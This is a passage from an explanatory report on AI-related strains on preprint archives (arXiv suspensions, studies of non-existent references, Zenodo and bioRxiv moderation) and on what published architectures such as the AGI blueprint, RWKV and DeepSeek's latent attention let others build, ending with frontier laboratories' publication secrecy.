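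The pattern fits Contaldi's explanation, but another change affecting the same fields in early 2026 could have produced it. Submission counts also don't show which authors used agents or whether the additional papers are any good. In a survey he cites, mathematicians were the least likely to have adopted a popular coding agent, so his explanation works only if agents were unusually useful to those who did.

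Contaldi used Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, as an agent for his own paper. It collected the data, did the analysis and wrote the first draft in about 3.75 hours. Contaldi set the questions, reviewed the analysis and disclosed the model's role. He estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken at least a week. Zenodo's distinction between AI as a tool and AI as the source of research is little help to moderators screening a paper made this way.

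The monthly limit may do little to reduce the total. About two thirds of the growth in mathematics came from more distinct authors, and most of the rest came from higher output per author and smaller teams. By 23 October 2026, arXiv had already received 14% more papers than in all of October 2025. Contaldi notes that arXiv, when it announced the limit, attributed part of the surge to a small number of authors who submit very many papers. In a statement quoted by The Insider, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, similarly said that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Contaldi's figures don't rule this out, because his author counts exclude papers that moderators rejected.

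### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references, and these are easier to count than most errors because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles.

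They first searched for each cited title in two databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a match for 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic references and to correct titles that their software had extracted badly. This reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

Typing errors and obscure sources left some references unmatched even before ChatGPT, so the researchers took the earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. For example, if 1% of references had no match before language models and 1.4% have none now, the method attributes 0.4% of references to hallucination. It estimates the total number of fake references but does not identify which ones are fake.

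| Collection | Papers examined | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated non-existent references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807, a 10% sample | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The widely quoted total of 146,932 for 2025 is partly a projection, because the data end in August and the researchers assumed that the trend continued. Almost two thirds of the August estimate comes from journal articles in PubMed Central, although Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) described the total as coming from four preprint sites. The excess could also include ordinary errors if those have become more common since 2022, but the method misses citations of real papers for claims they don't contain,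 which Zhao and colleagues consider a more common problem.

To assess arXiv's moderation, the team also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were non-existent, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators were therefore disproportionately rejecting papers with non-existent references, even though they don't systematically check reference lists. But they rejected far fewer papers than they accepted, and the team estimated that 78.8% of all non-existent references passed moderation.

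That percentage refers to references, so it doesn't mean that moderators accepted 78.8% of fabricated papers. Most of the increase came from papers in which only a small share of the references had no match. A paper on an architecture can contain one invented reference and still report genuine experiments. The team also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there. This sample leaves out papers that journals rejected, so it doesn't show whether peer review catches more or less than arXiv's moderation.

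### One-year suspensions for unchecked AI output

On 14 May 2026, Dietterich announced that arXiv would suspend authors for a year if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. Such evidence includes invented references and chatbot remarks left in the text, such as an instruction to replace illustrative data with real numbers. He reasoned that if the authors had not checked the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". arXiv already held authors responsible for everything in their papers, so CERN Courier (2026) described the change as a matter of enforcement.

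A moderator flags a suspected case, and a section chair must confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes the penalty. The author can appeal, according to ETV Bharat (2026). Dietterich wrote that after the year ends, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before they can go on arXiv. In July, however, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement and that arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, typically lifting the restriction after three such papers.

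Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher at the Donders Institute, who objected that one careless mistake could have permanent consequences. Sigurðsson's version answers much of that objection, though three reviewed papers could still take an author years. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, asked how each author could verify a citation in a language that only a colleague reads.

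ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* argued that suspending dozens of people for one person's error was harsh, and that arXiv has no equivalent ban for poor evidence or illogical arguments. Sigurðsson said that for papers with thousands of authors, arXiv would leave the main sanction to the collaboration, but this exception does not help small teams. The objection to suspending co-authors is weaker for invented references than for technical mistakes, since any co-author can look up whether a paper exists.

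It may also be hard to apply the rule consistently. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University noted that arXiv may post thousands of papers with invented references every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, and if they pursued only a few cases, other authors would have little reason to change their behaviour. Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, told Times Higher Education that she welcomed the rule as a measure against companies that sell papers.

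arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, but current tools for checking references make many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five of them on 104 references that they had verified by hand, of which 71 were sound and 33 had problems. The best at finding problems, RefChecker, detected 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the sound references. HalluCiteChecker made the fewest false accusations, 20, but missed 15 problems.

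The test used only three documents, but suppose RefChecker had the same error rates on 10,000 arXiv references. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated, about 39 of those references would be non-existent. RefChecker would detect about 38 of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 sound ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, so an automatic penalty could affect many innocent authors. A person has to check a flagged reference before anyone can treat it as evidence. arXiv's requirement that a section chair confirm each case is therefore essential, but it adds to the workload that the rule was supposed to reduce.

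### Wrong decisions and appeals

Moderators also reject sound papers, but nobody knows how often. Zhao and colleagues analysed the references of almost 31,000 rejected manuscripts but did not test how many of the manuscripts were sound. Checking how many later passed peer review would give a rough estimate, but the count would include legitimate rejections as well as mistakes, because arXiv sometimes declines papers that a journal has accepted.

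An author can appeal an arXiv decision, but may first have to get the paper accepted for publication elsewhere. Section chairs check whether moderators followed the procedure and seldom overrule them on content. Appeal decisions are final and come without feedback. This protects volunteers from long arguments with rejected authors, but the programmer might never learn whether the problem was the design, the writing or the lack of experiments.

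Zenodo's policies on content and AI refer authors with doubtful cases to its support team but do not set out an appeal procedure. A mistake by the spam system can affect more than one paper because the system acts on accounts. When arXiv moderators decline a paper before posting, readers have not yet had anything to cite, whereas a paper on Zenodo may already have citations when moderators remove it. Its DOI then leads to a tombstone page, and readers who want to check a citation need another copy. Independent authors therefore have good reason to keep a copy elsewhere. Zenodo still has reason to remove spam after publication, since spam that stays online can keep attracting citations.

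### Whether anyone checks for danger

These checks do not assess whether a design is dangerous. Zenodo's category of harmful content covers links to phishing, malware and similar sites. The only purpose Zenodo excludes is military, because CERN's founding convention forbids work for military requirements. arXiv's listed reasons for declining a paper concern matters such as scholarship, subject, format, copyright and offensive images. Both lists are open-ended, so either archive could refuse a dangerous architecture, but neither archive tells moderators to look for one.

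Zenodo's staff are aware that people can misuse open research. In *The dark corners of open science*, Ioannidis, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that open platforms can "inadvertently facilitate unethical uses of openly shared research". They called for better governance, spam classifiers and community moderation. A spam classifier is unlikely to stop a real researcher from posting a well-written paper that describes a dangerous design.

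Before the biology archive bioRxiv or its medical counterpart, medRxiv, posts a paper, staff check it for problems such as plagiarism. A scientist or health professional then considers whether its content could endanger patients or the public. This includes checking for dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also be used to cause harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, bioRxiv stopped accepting papers that predicted treatments from computer modelling alone, because people might have acted on false claims.

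This check would be difficult to copy for AI architectures. A biologist can recognise an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily, and the paper usually reports whether it worked. What an architecture can do depends on the training data, the computing power and the weights, so a moderator with only a description would have to predict the capabilities of a system that may not exist yet. arXiv's moderators know the field and see papers before readers do. Zenodo's moderators lack that expertise and see records only after publication, so crawlers may have copied a record by the time it is removed. For now, the decision to release an architecture depends on whatever review its authors carry out before they upload it.

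## What a published architecture lets others build

The stakes of uploading a design depend on what the upload contains. The table shows how much each kind of disclosure would help a team of engineers build a new architecture they found online, if they know how to train language models but have no contact with the author.

| What the author publishes | What the team can do | What the team must still supply |
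|---|---|---|
| A list of modules and their purposes | Discuss the idea and invent a design that fits it | Nearly everything, including what each module computes |
| Equations and sizes | Write the program and test it on a small scale | Code, training settings, data and computing power |
| Working code | Run the author's version and compare it with the paper | Training settings, data and computing power |
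| The full training recipe, with data | Train an equivalent model | Computing power, and people to keep a long run going |
| Weights, with code to run them | Use and adapt the model at once | Hardware to run it, and the recipe if they want to rebuild it |

The rows do not always build on each other, since many developers release weights without the recipe.

### The AGI Unified Theory Blueprint

The *AGI Unified Theory Blueprint* is a proposal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Derek Van Derven released it in 2025 and has since published longer editions. The January 2026 edition (Van Derven, 2026) has 118 modules. *A 119-Module Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Blueprint* (2026) followed on 4 February, and *Visual-Symbolic Reasoning for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), with 128 modules, on 26 February. The 128-module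 record was still on Zenodo on 1 May 2026, and the January record directs readers to it.

*Neurosymbolic Multimodal Cognitive Architecture (NMCA)* (Van Derven, 2026) proposes that a machine should think in pictures. It would build rough internal scenes, store them in a memory made of symbols, and check new beliefs against old ones. The full text gives most modules a stated function, an analogy and a list of other modules they connect to. Module 10, for example, consists of "modular memory blocks that can scale infinitely", like Lego bricks. To build it, an engineer would need to know what a block contains, how the system finds the right one and what it does when the hardware is full. The text later suggests software for each module, in this case a graph database spread over several machines, but does not define the data that the database would store.

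The timing is also unclear. Module 120 limits the system's internal loop to one cycle every 50 to 200 milliseconds, or 5 to 20 cycles a second, while a diagram of the running system shows a main cycle that repeats 1 to 5 times a second. These may be two different loops, but then an engineer has to work out how they interact.

An existing language model, such as Claude or GPT, does the central reasoning. Van Derven calls the rest of the architecture an "augmentation layer" around it. A prototype would therefore get most of its ability to plan and converse from a model that a company had already trained, so a test would have to separate what the 128 modules add from what the model can already do.

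The text includes a few lines of sample code for a simple prototype that stores beliefs such as "the fridge contains a banana". Its check for contradictions compares only the labels of two relations and reports a conflict whenever they differ. It would wrongly flag "the fridge contains a banana" and "the fridge cools the banana" as a conflict, and it would miss the conflict between "the fridge contains a banana" and "the fridge contains nothing" because both use the same relation. The code is only a sketch, and the text also suggests asking a language model to make the comparison.

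*Derek's AGI Demo*, a small interactive demo by derekv123, turns words into numbers using an old memory technique. It gives each consonant sound a digit and ignores vowels, so "garden" becomes 7412. The demo is meant to recall a scene from the code alone, but "carton" and "curtain" also become 7412, so the program needs other information to choose between them. The demo's page gives no measurements.

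#### Claims and tests

The claims vary between editions. On the project's website in January, *Visual Thought Unified Theory AGI* (Van Derven, 2026) called the blueprint "the most complete map to build an AGI ever written" and marked 55 of its 118 modules as implementable today, including one for ethical reasoning. The February description of *A 119-Module Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Blueprint* claims neither AGI nor operational viability. The latest Zenodo record describes a "conceptual design only".

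None of the three Zenodo descriptions includes a test result. In *Responsible Disclosure, Ethical Oversight, and Research Documentation* (dated June 2025 and later updated), Van Derven wrote that he had built nothing beyond the blueprint. A companion statement, *Responsible Disclosure, Intent, and Ethical Positioning Statement* (Van Derven, 2025), adds that ChatGPT helped generate almost all of the text, and that his own contributions were the ideas of visual thought and the memory technique. The 55 labels are therefore Van Derven's expectations. They may be right for modules that correspond to ordinary software, such as one that allocates computing resources, but nobody has shown that the modules work together.

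#### Warnings and contacts before release

The January website warns readers not to deploy any module without all the safety modules, because partial builds "could have catastrophic consequences". But the full text advises developers to start with a minimal loop of four parts, none of which is a safety module: a language model, a memory, a contradiction checker and a simple ranking of goals. The two conflict unless the warning applies only to a system much more capable than the prototype. Either way, the warning is not evidence of danger, because it depends on the same untested claims about what the design could do.

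Van Derven reports emailing the blueprint to DARPA, the US military's research agency, and to other agencies and researchers on 27 and 28 April 2025, then uploading it to Zenodo and several other sites in May. He received no reply. An early version of the website, *Multimodal Cognitive System* (Van Derven, 2025), gives 20 April as the publication date, a week before the emails. His timeline gives the same date for a patent draft, so the website's date may refer to that draft. No independent record of the emails exists, and the lack of a reply does not show whether anyone read the design or considered it safe.

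Moderators at LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, rejected a post about the blueprint. Their standard reasons were that the writing seemed to come from long conversations with a chatbot that praises every idea, that it fell below the forum's standard for posts on AI, and that new users' posts that mainly link to archive papers usually turn out to be speculation. The moderators conceded that this one might be fine, but said they had no time to examine each theory. Because they screened the post by outward signs, the rejection does not identify an error in the design.

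Van Derven reports that Figshare deleted the document for breaching its terms and that Authorea removed it without a specific reason, while Zenodo kept it. None of these decisions amounts to a technical review.

With this blueprint, the team could write a chatbot that records its beliefs in a graph and uses a language model to look for conflicts. They would have to design nearly everything else themselves, so most of the document belongs in the first row of the table.

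Another Zenodo preprint, *AGI A Concrete Persistent-World, Skill-Compiling, Causally-Grounded Architecture Beyond Transformer LLMs* (2026), is meant to be more specific. According to its abstract, it includes module interfaces, training objectives and a control loop, which would bring it closer to the second row. The abstract also describes a memory system that "guarantees stable lifelong learning under finite storage" and a way to generate new tests automatically. It gives no score for any system on those tests, so the guarantee is best read as a claim still to be proved.

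### RWKV, from a code release to trained models

RWKV also began outside a large laboratory, but its developer, Bo Peng, who publishes as BlinkDL, released code early, and others later helped test it. Peng started the work in 2020, according to the project's wiki. The homepage labels that history as AI-written, so the papers and code are better evidence for technical details.

The first Zenodo record, *RWKV-LM*, is dated 13 August 2021. Its description mentions an attached model with six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. A model that size has around 20 million weights, but the only file in the record is 539 kB, enough for about 270,000 weights at two bytes each. The model was probably attached to the release on GitHub, and Zenodo copied only the code.

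The DOI also leads to an early design. According to the wiki, version 1 calculated each output from all the previous tokens, and Peng introduced the fixed-size memory that RWKV is known for in version 2. Later releases have their own records, such as *RWKV-LM* (2023) for version 5. The 2021 record is good evidence of when Peng released the first code, but it isn't evidence that he had already worked out the later architecture.

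#### The recurrence

RWKV is a recurrent neural network, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, called the state, that stays the same size however long the text gets. In an ordinary transformer, every new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the length. Older recurrent networks avoided this quadratic growth but were slow to train, because each step needed the result of the one before. *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) presented a design that does most of its training calculations in parallel and still runs as a recurrent network afterwards.

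As in attention, each token $t$ has a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The layer keeps two running totals, $a$ and $b$, which start at zero. For each number in the vectors, it computes:

$$\text{wkv}_t = \frac{a_{t-1} + e^{u+k_t}v_t}{b_{t-1} + e^{u+k_t}}$$

$$a_t = e^{-w}a_{t-1} + e^{k_t}v_t, \qquad b_t = e^{-w}b_{t-1} + e^{k_t}$$

The result is a weighted average of the values so far. The decay $w$, which the model learns in training, makes older tokens count for less, and $u$ adjusts the weight of the current one. Suppose three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3, all the keys and $u$ are zero, and the decay halves a token's weight at each step. After two tokens, $a$ is 2.5 and $b$ is 1.5. The result for the third token is $(2.5+3)/(1.5+1) = 2.2$, slightly above the plain average of 2 because recent tokens count for more. The layer needs only the totals $a$ and $b$ from the first two tokens, so it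 can discard the tokens themselves.

The memory saving is large. According to the wiki, this version's state holds five numbers per layer for each number in the model's vectors. The biggest model in the 2023 paper has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, so its state holds about a million numbers. An ordinary transformer of the same width and depth stores 409,600 numbers for every token, so it would need more memory than RWKV from the third token on.

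The saving limits how the model can use earlier text. In a transformer, the current token's query determines which earlier tokens matter. In this version of RWKV, an earlier token's weight depends on its own key and its age, and the model cannot go back for a forgotten detail if a later question makes it important. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that this could hurt performance on tasks that need exact recall over long texts. The model was also unusually sensitive to the order of information in a prompt. Reordering the prompt raised its score on one task from 44.2% to 74.8%.

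#### Training and results

Reproducing these results efficiently would have required more than the equations. Peng and colleagues wrote a special GPU program for the recurrence (GPUs are the chips that developers use to train most AI models) and found that the choice of starting weights strongly affected how fast and how well the model learned. They published these details along with the code and weights.

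They trained six models, from 169 million to 14 billion weights, on 330 billion tokens from the Pile, an open collection of text. Stability AI, a company that develops image and language models, provided the computing power. Based on the paper's operation counts, training the largest model took about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. On GPUs that each do 150 trillion useful operations a second, that is about 51,000 GPU-hours, or more than eight months on a machine with eight GPUs. An independent developer could design and code the architecture, but needed a sponsor to test it at this size.

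The team compared RWKV with Pythia, OPT and BLOOM, three families of transformers trained with similar amounts of computing power, and found that it performed about as well on average across twelve language tests. Pythia is the best comparison because its developers also used the Pile, while differences in training data could affect the comparisons with OPT and BLOOM. The team left out models trained on far more text for their size, such as LLaMA, which made the comparison of architectures fairer but means the result does not show that RWKV matched the best open models of 2023.

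RWKV is now a project of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software. The seventh version has a more flexible state, and in August 2026 the project released a model with 7.2 billion weights. Its page on Hugging Face, RWKV, gives full instructions for running it but reports no evaluation of safety, bias or factual accuracy. Anyone can download and adapt the model, but rebuilding it would be harder. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *RWKV* entry, the developers list some of the training datasets without detailing how they used them. The entry also lists a model from November 2025 with 13.3 billion weights, slightly fewer than the largest 2023 model had. RWKV is a working architecture with an active community, but the developers have not shown that it performs well at the size of the leading models.

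### DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that publishes technical reports and weights for its main models, introduced multi-head latent attention in *DeepSeek-V2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024). This technique addresses the same memory problem as RWKV but keeps attention.

When a transformer writes text, it stores the keys and values of all the earlier tokens so that it does not have to compute them again. It does this separately for each attention head, one of the parallel attention operations in a layer. With 128 heads, and keys and values of 128 numbers each, every token takes up:

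$$2 \times 128 \times 128 = 32{,}768 \text{ numbers per layer}$$

DeepSeek's design stores a compressed version instead. Let $h_t$ be the vector for token $t$ as it enters the layer. The layer computes a short vector $c_t$ and a small extra key $k^R_t$:

$$c_t = W^{D}h_t, \qquad k^R_t = \text{RoPE}(W^{R}h_t)$$

It can then reconstruct the key and value for each head $i$ when it needs them:

$$k_{t,i} = [\,W^{K}_i c_t \,;\; k^R_t\,], \qquad v_{t,i} = W^{V}_i c_t$$

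The square brackets join two vectors end to end. RoPE is a standard method of marking a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its vector. The layer stores only $c_t$, with 512 numbers, and $k^R_t$, with 64, which all the heads share:

$$512 + 64 = 576 \text{ numbers per layer}$$

This is 57 times less than ordinary attention. The model does not even have to reconstruct the keys in full. To compare a query $q_i$ with the compressed part of a key, it uses the identity:

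$$q_i^\top (W^{K}_i c_t) = \big((W^{K}_i)^\top q_i\big)^\top c_t$$

The model can multiply the query by the matrix once, then compare the result directly with every stored $c_t$. Rotating the reconstructed keys would prevent this, because a rotation that differs from token to token would come between the query and the matrix. DeepSeek therefore put the position information in the separate 64-number key.

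DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, has 61 of these layers. For one text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, latent attention stores 9 GB. Ordinary attention with the same heads would store about 512 GB, enough to fill more than six 80 GB GPUs.

However, the factor of 57 depends on the comparison. Many models already used grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. With eight groups of the same size, that method stores $2 \times 8 \times 128 = 2{,}048$ numbers per token and layer, about 3.6 times as many as DeepSeek's design.

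A competent engineer could implement these equations in days. *TransMLA* (Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed that a team can also add latent attention to a model someone else has trained. The researchers converted a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and cut its stored keys and values by 93%. They reported that it regained its original performance after further training on 6 billion tokens, compared with the 2 trillion Meta had used to train the original. When open weights are also available, adopting a published design can therefore take little additional training.

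#### The rest of DeepSeek-V3

Building a model like DeepSeek-V3 from scratch takes much more. It has 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) breaks down the computing time on H800 GPUs:

| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 |
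| Further training to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

Training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs. On a single machine with eight GPUs, it would take almost 40 years, even if the model fitted in memory.

DeepSeek estimated that its training run cost $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. News coverage often treated this as the cost of creating the model, but the figure excludes earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data, as well as the company's spending on staff and equipment. A team copying the published design could avoid some of the failed experiments, which may save it money beyond the $5.576 million. It would still need to do the training run and, because DeepSeek did not release its data, collect its own text.

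Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, adopted latent attention and a layout similar to DeepSeek-V3's for its own model, as it explained in *Kimi K2* (2025). It halved the number of attention heads to 64, increased the total number of weights to about a trillion and trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's publications gave Moonshot a tested design to start from, and Moonshot supplied the data and computing power.

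### How much designs contribute to progress

Beyond these individual cases, researchers study how much of the improvement in AI comes from better methods and how much from larger training runs. They measure better methods, or algorithmic progress, by how much less computing power a model needs to reach the same performance. Algorithmic progress includes improvements in training methods as well as architectures.

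In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a model of how performance depends on a system's size, its data and its year of publication. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Growth in computing power still contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did.

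This is a historical estimate based on published models, and it attributes to algorithms whatever improvement remains after accounting for size and data. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of that improvement in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The earlier work implied, by their account, a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without important innovations from the period and found that these innovations explained a gain of less than tenfold. From other studies, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of ten. Together these come to under 100-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

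To find the rest, they trained models of different sizes and compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that researchers used for language before. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing power. If an old and a new architecture both improve along smooth curves but the new one's is steeper, the factor by which the new one saves computing power is:

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} \propto C_{\text{new}}^{\,r-1}$$

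Here $C$ is the computing power each needs to reach the same performance, and $r$ is the steepness of the new curve divided by that of the old one. If $r$ were 1.2, for example, a training run a thousand times larger would make the saving four times bigger. Using their own experiments and published estimates, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from replacing LSTMs with transformers. The gains from most of the other innovations they tested depended little on size.

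The exact figure of 6,930 is uncertain because it relies on extending curves well beyond the models that were trained. The dependence on size matters more here. If an architecture has a steeper curve, a company that can afford a huge training run gains more from the published paper than a small team does, and the small team's tests may not show how valuable or powerful the design is.

Neither study measures the effect of publication. Other researchers would have invented some of the published designs soon afterwards, and companies may use unpublished ones that neither team could include. The evidence shows that an architecture can matter a great deal, but the transformer is exceptional, and the average new design on an archive is unlikely to bring a similar gain.

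### Why open models are only months behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Even if companies keep most of their architectures secret, this lag doesn't show that secrecy fails or that published designs make up for it, because it compares finished models, and many things affect when those come out.

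Developers of open models have their own researchers and large clusters, and may reach a design independently. They can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without knowing its architecture by training on its answers, a method called distillation. Engineers change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Comparing models by release date and test score adds further uncertainty, since a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a developer may tune a model for those tests.

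Publication can also shorten or lengthen the lag between open and closed developers. Papers from closed laboratories help open developers catch up, but closed laboratories can use open research too. If a company combines DeepSeek's latent attention with unpublished methods and a bigger training run, DeepSeek's openness may help its competitor stay ahead.

To isolate the effect of access to a particular design, researchers would need similar teams with similar data and computing power, only some of which had that access. Companies don't run such experiments. A more practical approach is to follow one design at a time and record who adopted it, how soon, and what they gained over their previous method. Moonshot's adoption of latent attention is a clear example of transfer, but it isn't enough to determine how much later Kimi K2 would have appeared without that design.

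### Checking an architecture claim

A reader can do several checks without training a large model. If there is code, it should run and match the paper. To test the match, the reader can choose one equation, find the corresponding lines and feed them a small example with a known answer, such as the three values used above for RWKV. The reader can also inspect the files. For example, the size of the 2021 RWKV archive shows that it doesn't contain the model in its description.

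Baselines are the existing systems with which a paper compares its own. A fair baseline uses the same data and a similar amount of computing power, and has been tuned with as much effort. The 2021 RWKV record gives a score of 0.72 bits per character on enwik8, a standard sample of Wikipedia, where lower is better. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) had reported 0.99 for a model with 277 million weights, more than ten times as many as the RWKV model. Such a small model is unlikely to have been that much better. The two scores may come from different parts of the text or different methods of counting, and the record gives no baseline that would explain the gap. The 2023 paper's comparison with Pythia is much more convincing.

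When a design has several new parts, the authors should also report ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part and leave the rest unchanged. Otherwise a better dataset or a longer training run could explain the improvement. DeepSeek trained pairs of models that differed mainly in their attention, and *DeepSeek-V2* reports that the versions with latent attention did better overall while storing far fewer numbers. Removing each module of the 128-module blueprint in turn would take 128 experiments, plus a test of the full system. A sensible first experiment would compare the language model with and without the four-part prototype, on tasks chosen in advance.

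A result at one model size may not hold at another, so tests at several sizes are useful. Peng and colleagues trained 45 RWKV models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and found that performance improved along a smooth curve, as it does for transformers. The curve fitted the best results with an $r^2$ of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect fit. When they extended it to ten times more computing power, the fit was still good, at 0.875. This supports predictions somewhat beyond the tested range, but not for a model a thousand times larger.

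Independent replication is the strongest check on a design, because authors can easily miss their own mistakes. It requires another team to build the design, ideally from the paper alone, and get a similar result on its own data. Downloading the authors' weights and repeating their tests is easier and can reveal errors in the reported scores, but it doesn't show that the training recipe works. When a company with no stake in a design spends its own money on a large model that uses it, as Moonshot did with latent attention, that is good evidence that the design is practical, but weaker evidence that it is better than the alternatives unless the company also publishes a comparison. If a blueprint has no results, the first team to build it would be running the original experiment, and would have to decide what counts as success before reporting it.

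## What frontier laboratories publish and withhold

The companies behind the leading closed models publish test results and safety documents but say little about how they built the systems. OpenAI and Google published much more a few years ago. Outsiders now usually have neither the equations nor the code for these models, whereas anyone can compare RWKV's code with its equations or read the ablations behind DeepSeek's attention method.

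### From the transformer to GPT-4

The team that introduced the transformer in 2017 published its equations, layer sizes, training settings and code. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), was nearly as detailed, giving the model's size (175 billion weights in 96 layers), the text collections it was trained on, the share of each in the training data, and the total computation used. OpenAI kept the weights and sold access to the model, but a well-funded team could follow the description using its own data. Meta did roughly that in 2022 with OPT, whose largest version has the same number of weights.

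OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a transformer that OpenAI trained to predict the next token, using public and licensed data, and then adjusted with human feedback. It gives "no further details about the architecture (including model size)" and omits the hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

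The report does contain one substantial research result, on predicting a large model's performance from small ones. OpenAI fitted this curve:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used in training, $L$ is the final loss, and $c$ is the loss that no amount of computing power removes. OpenAI fitted the constants to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the curve predicted GPT-4's loss accurately. But the graph shows computing power relative to GPT-4's, which is set at 1, so readers can see that the method worked but not how much computing power any of the models used.

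Outsiders tried to work out the missing numbers. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) combined the graph with an older scaling law, assumed that losses on code and ordinary text were comparable, and estimated about 17 trillion weights and 28 trillion training tokens. Training such a model would take $2.9 \times 10^{27}$ operations by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. This would take 25,000 GPUs about 24 years at 150 trillion useful operations a second each, so the estimate is almost certainly much too high.

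Academic practice, by contrast, became more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open datasets rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Their estimate that 64% of the 2024 papers were reproducible is much weaker, because it relies on success rates from only 22 attempted replications. But the figures on sharing show that secrecy about flagship models is not part of a general trend in AI research.

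### Publication review at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The article cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Other outlets mostly repeated the Financial Times article, so their accounts don't independently confirm it.

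DeepMind's new rules reportedly included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former staff also said that DeepMind had held back work showing weak performance by Google's own models and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's, though protecting a design would not explain either decision.

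*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. The reply neither confirms nor denies the embargo.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian company Iris.ai, warned that the new rules would make DeepMind less willing to release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold is an imperfect example, because the reported embargo covered generative AI and Google earns much less from protein prediction than from generative AI.

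The rules may also have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks hiring, told Nolan that in mid-2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, and in the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Current and former employees also mentioned better pay elsewhere and low morale, so the effect of the publication rules alone is unknown. An embargo also protects less when staff leave for competitors. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, and a quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic.

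### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

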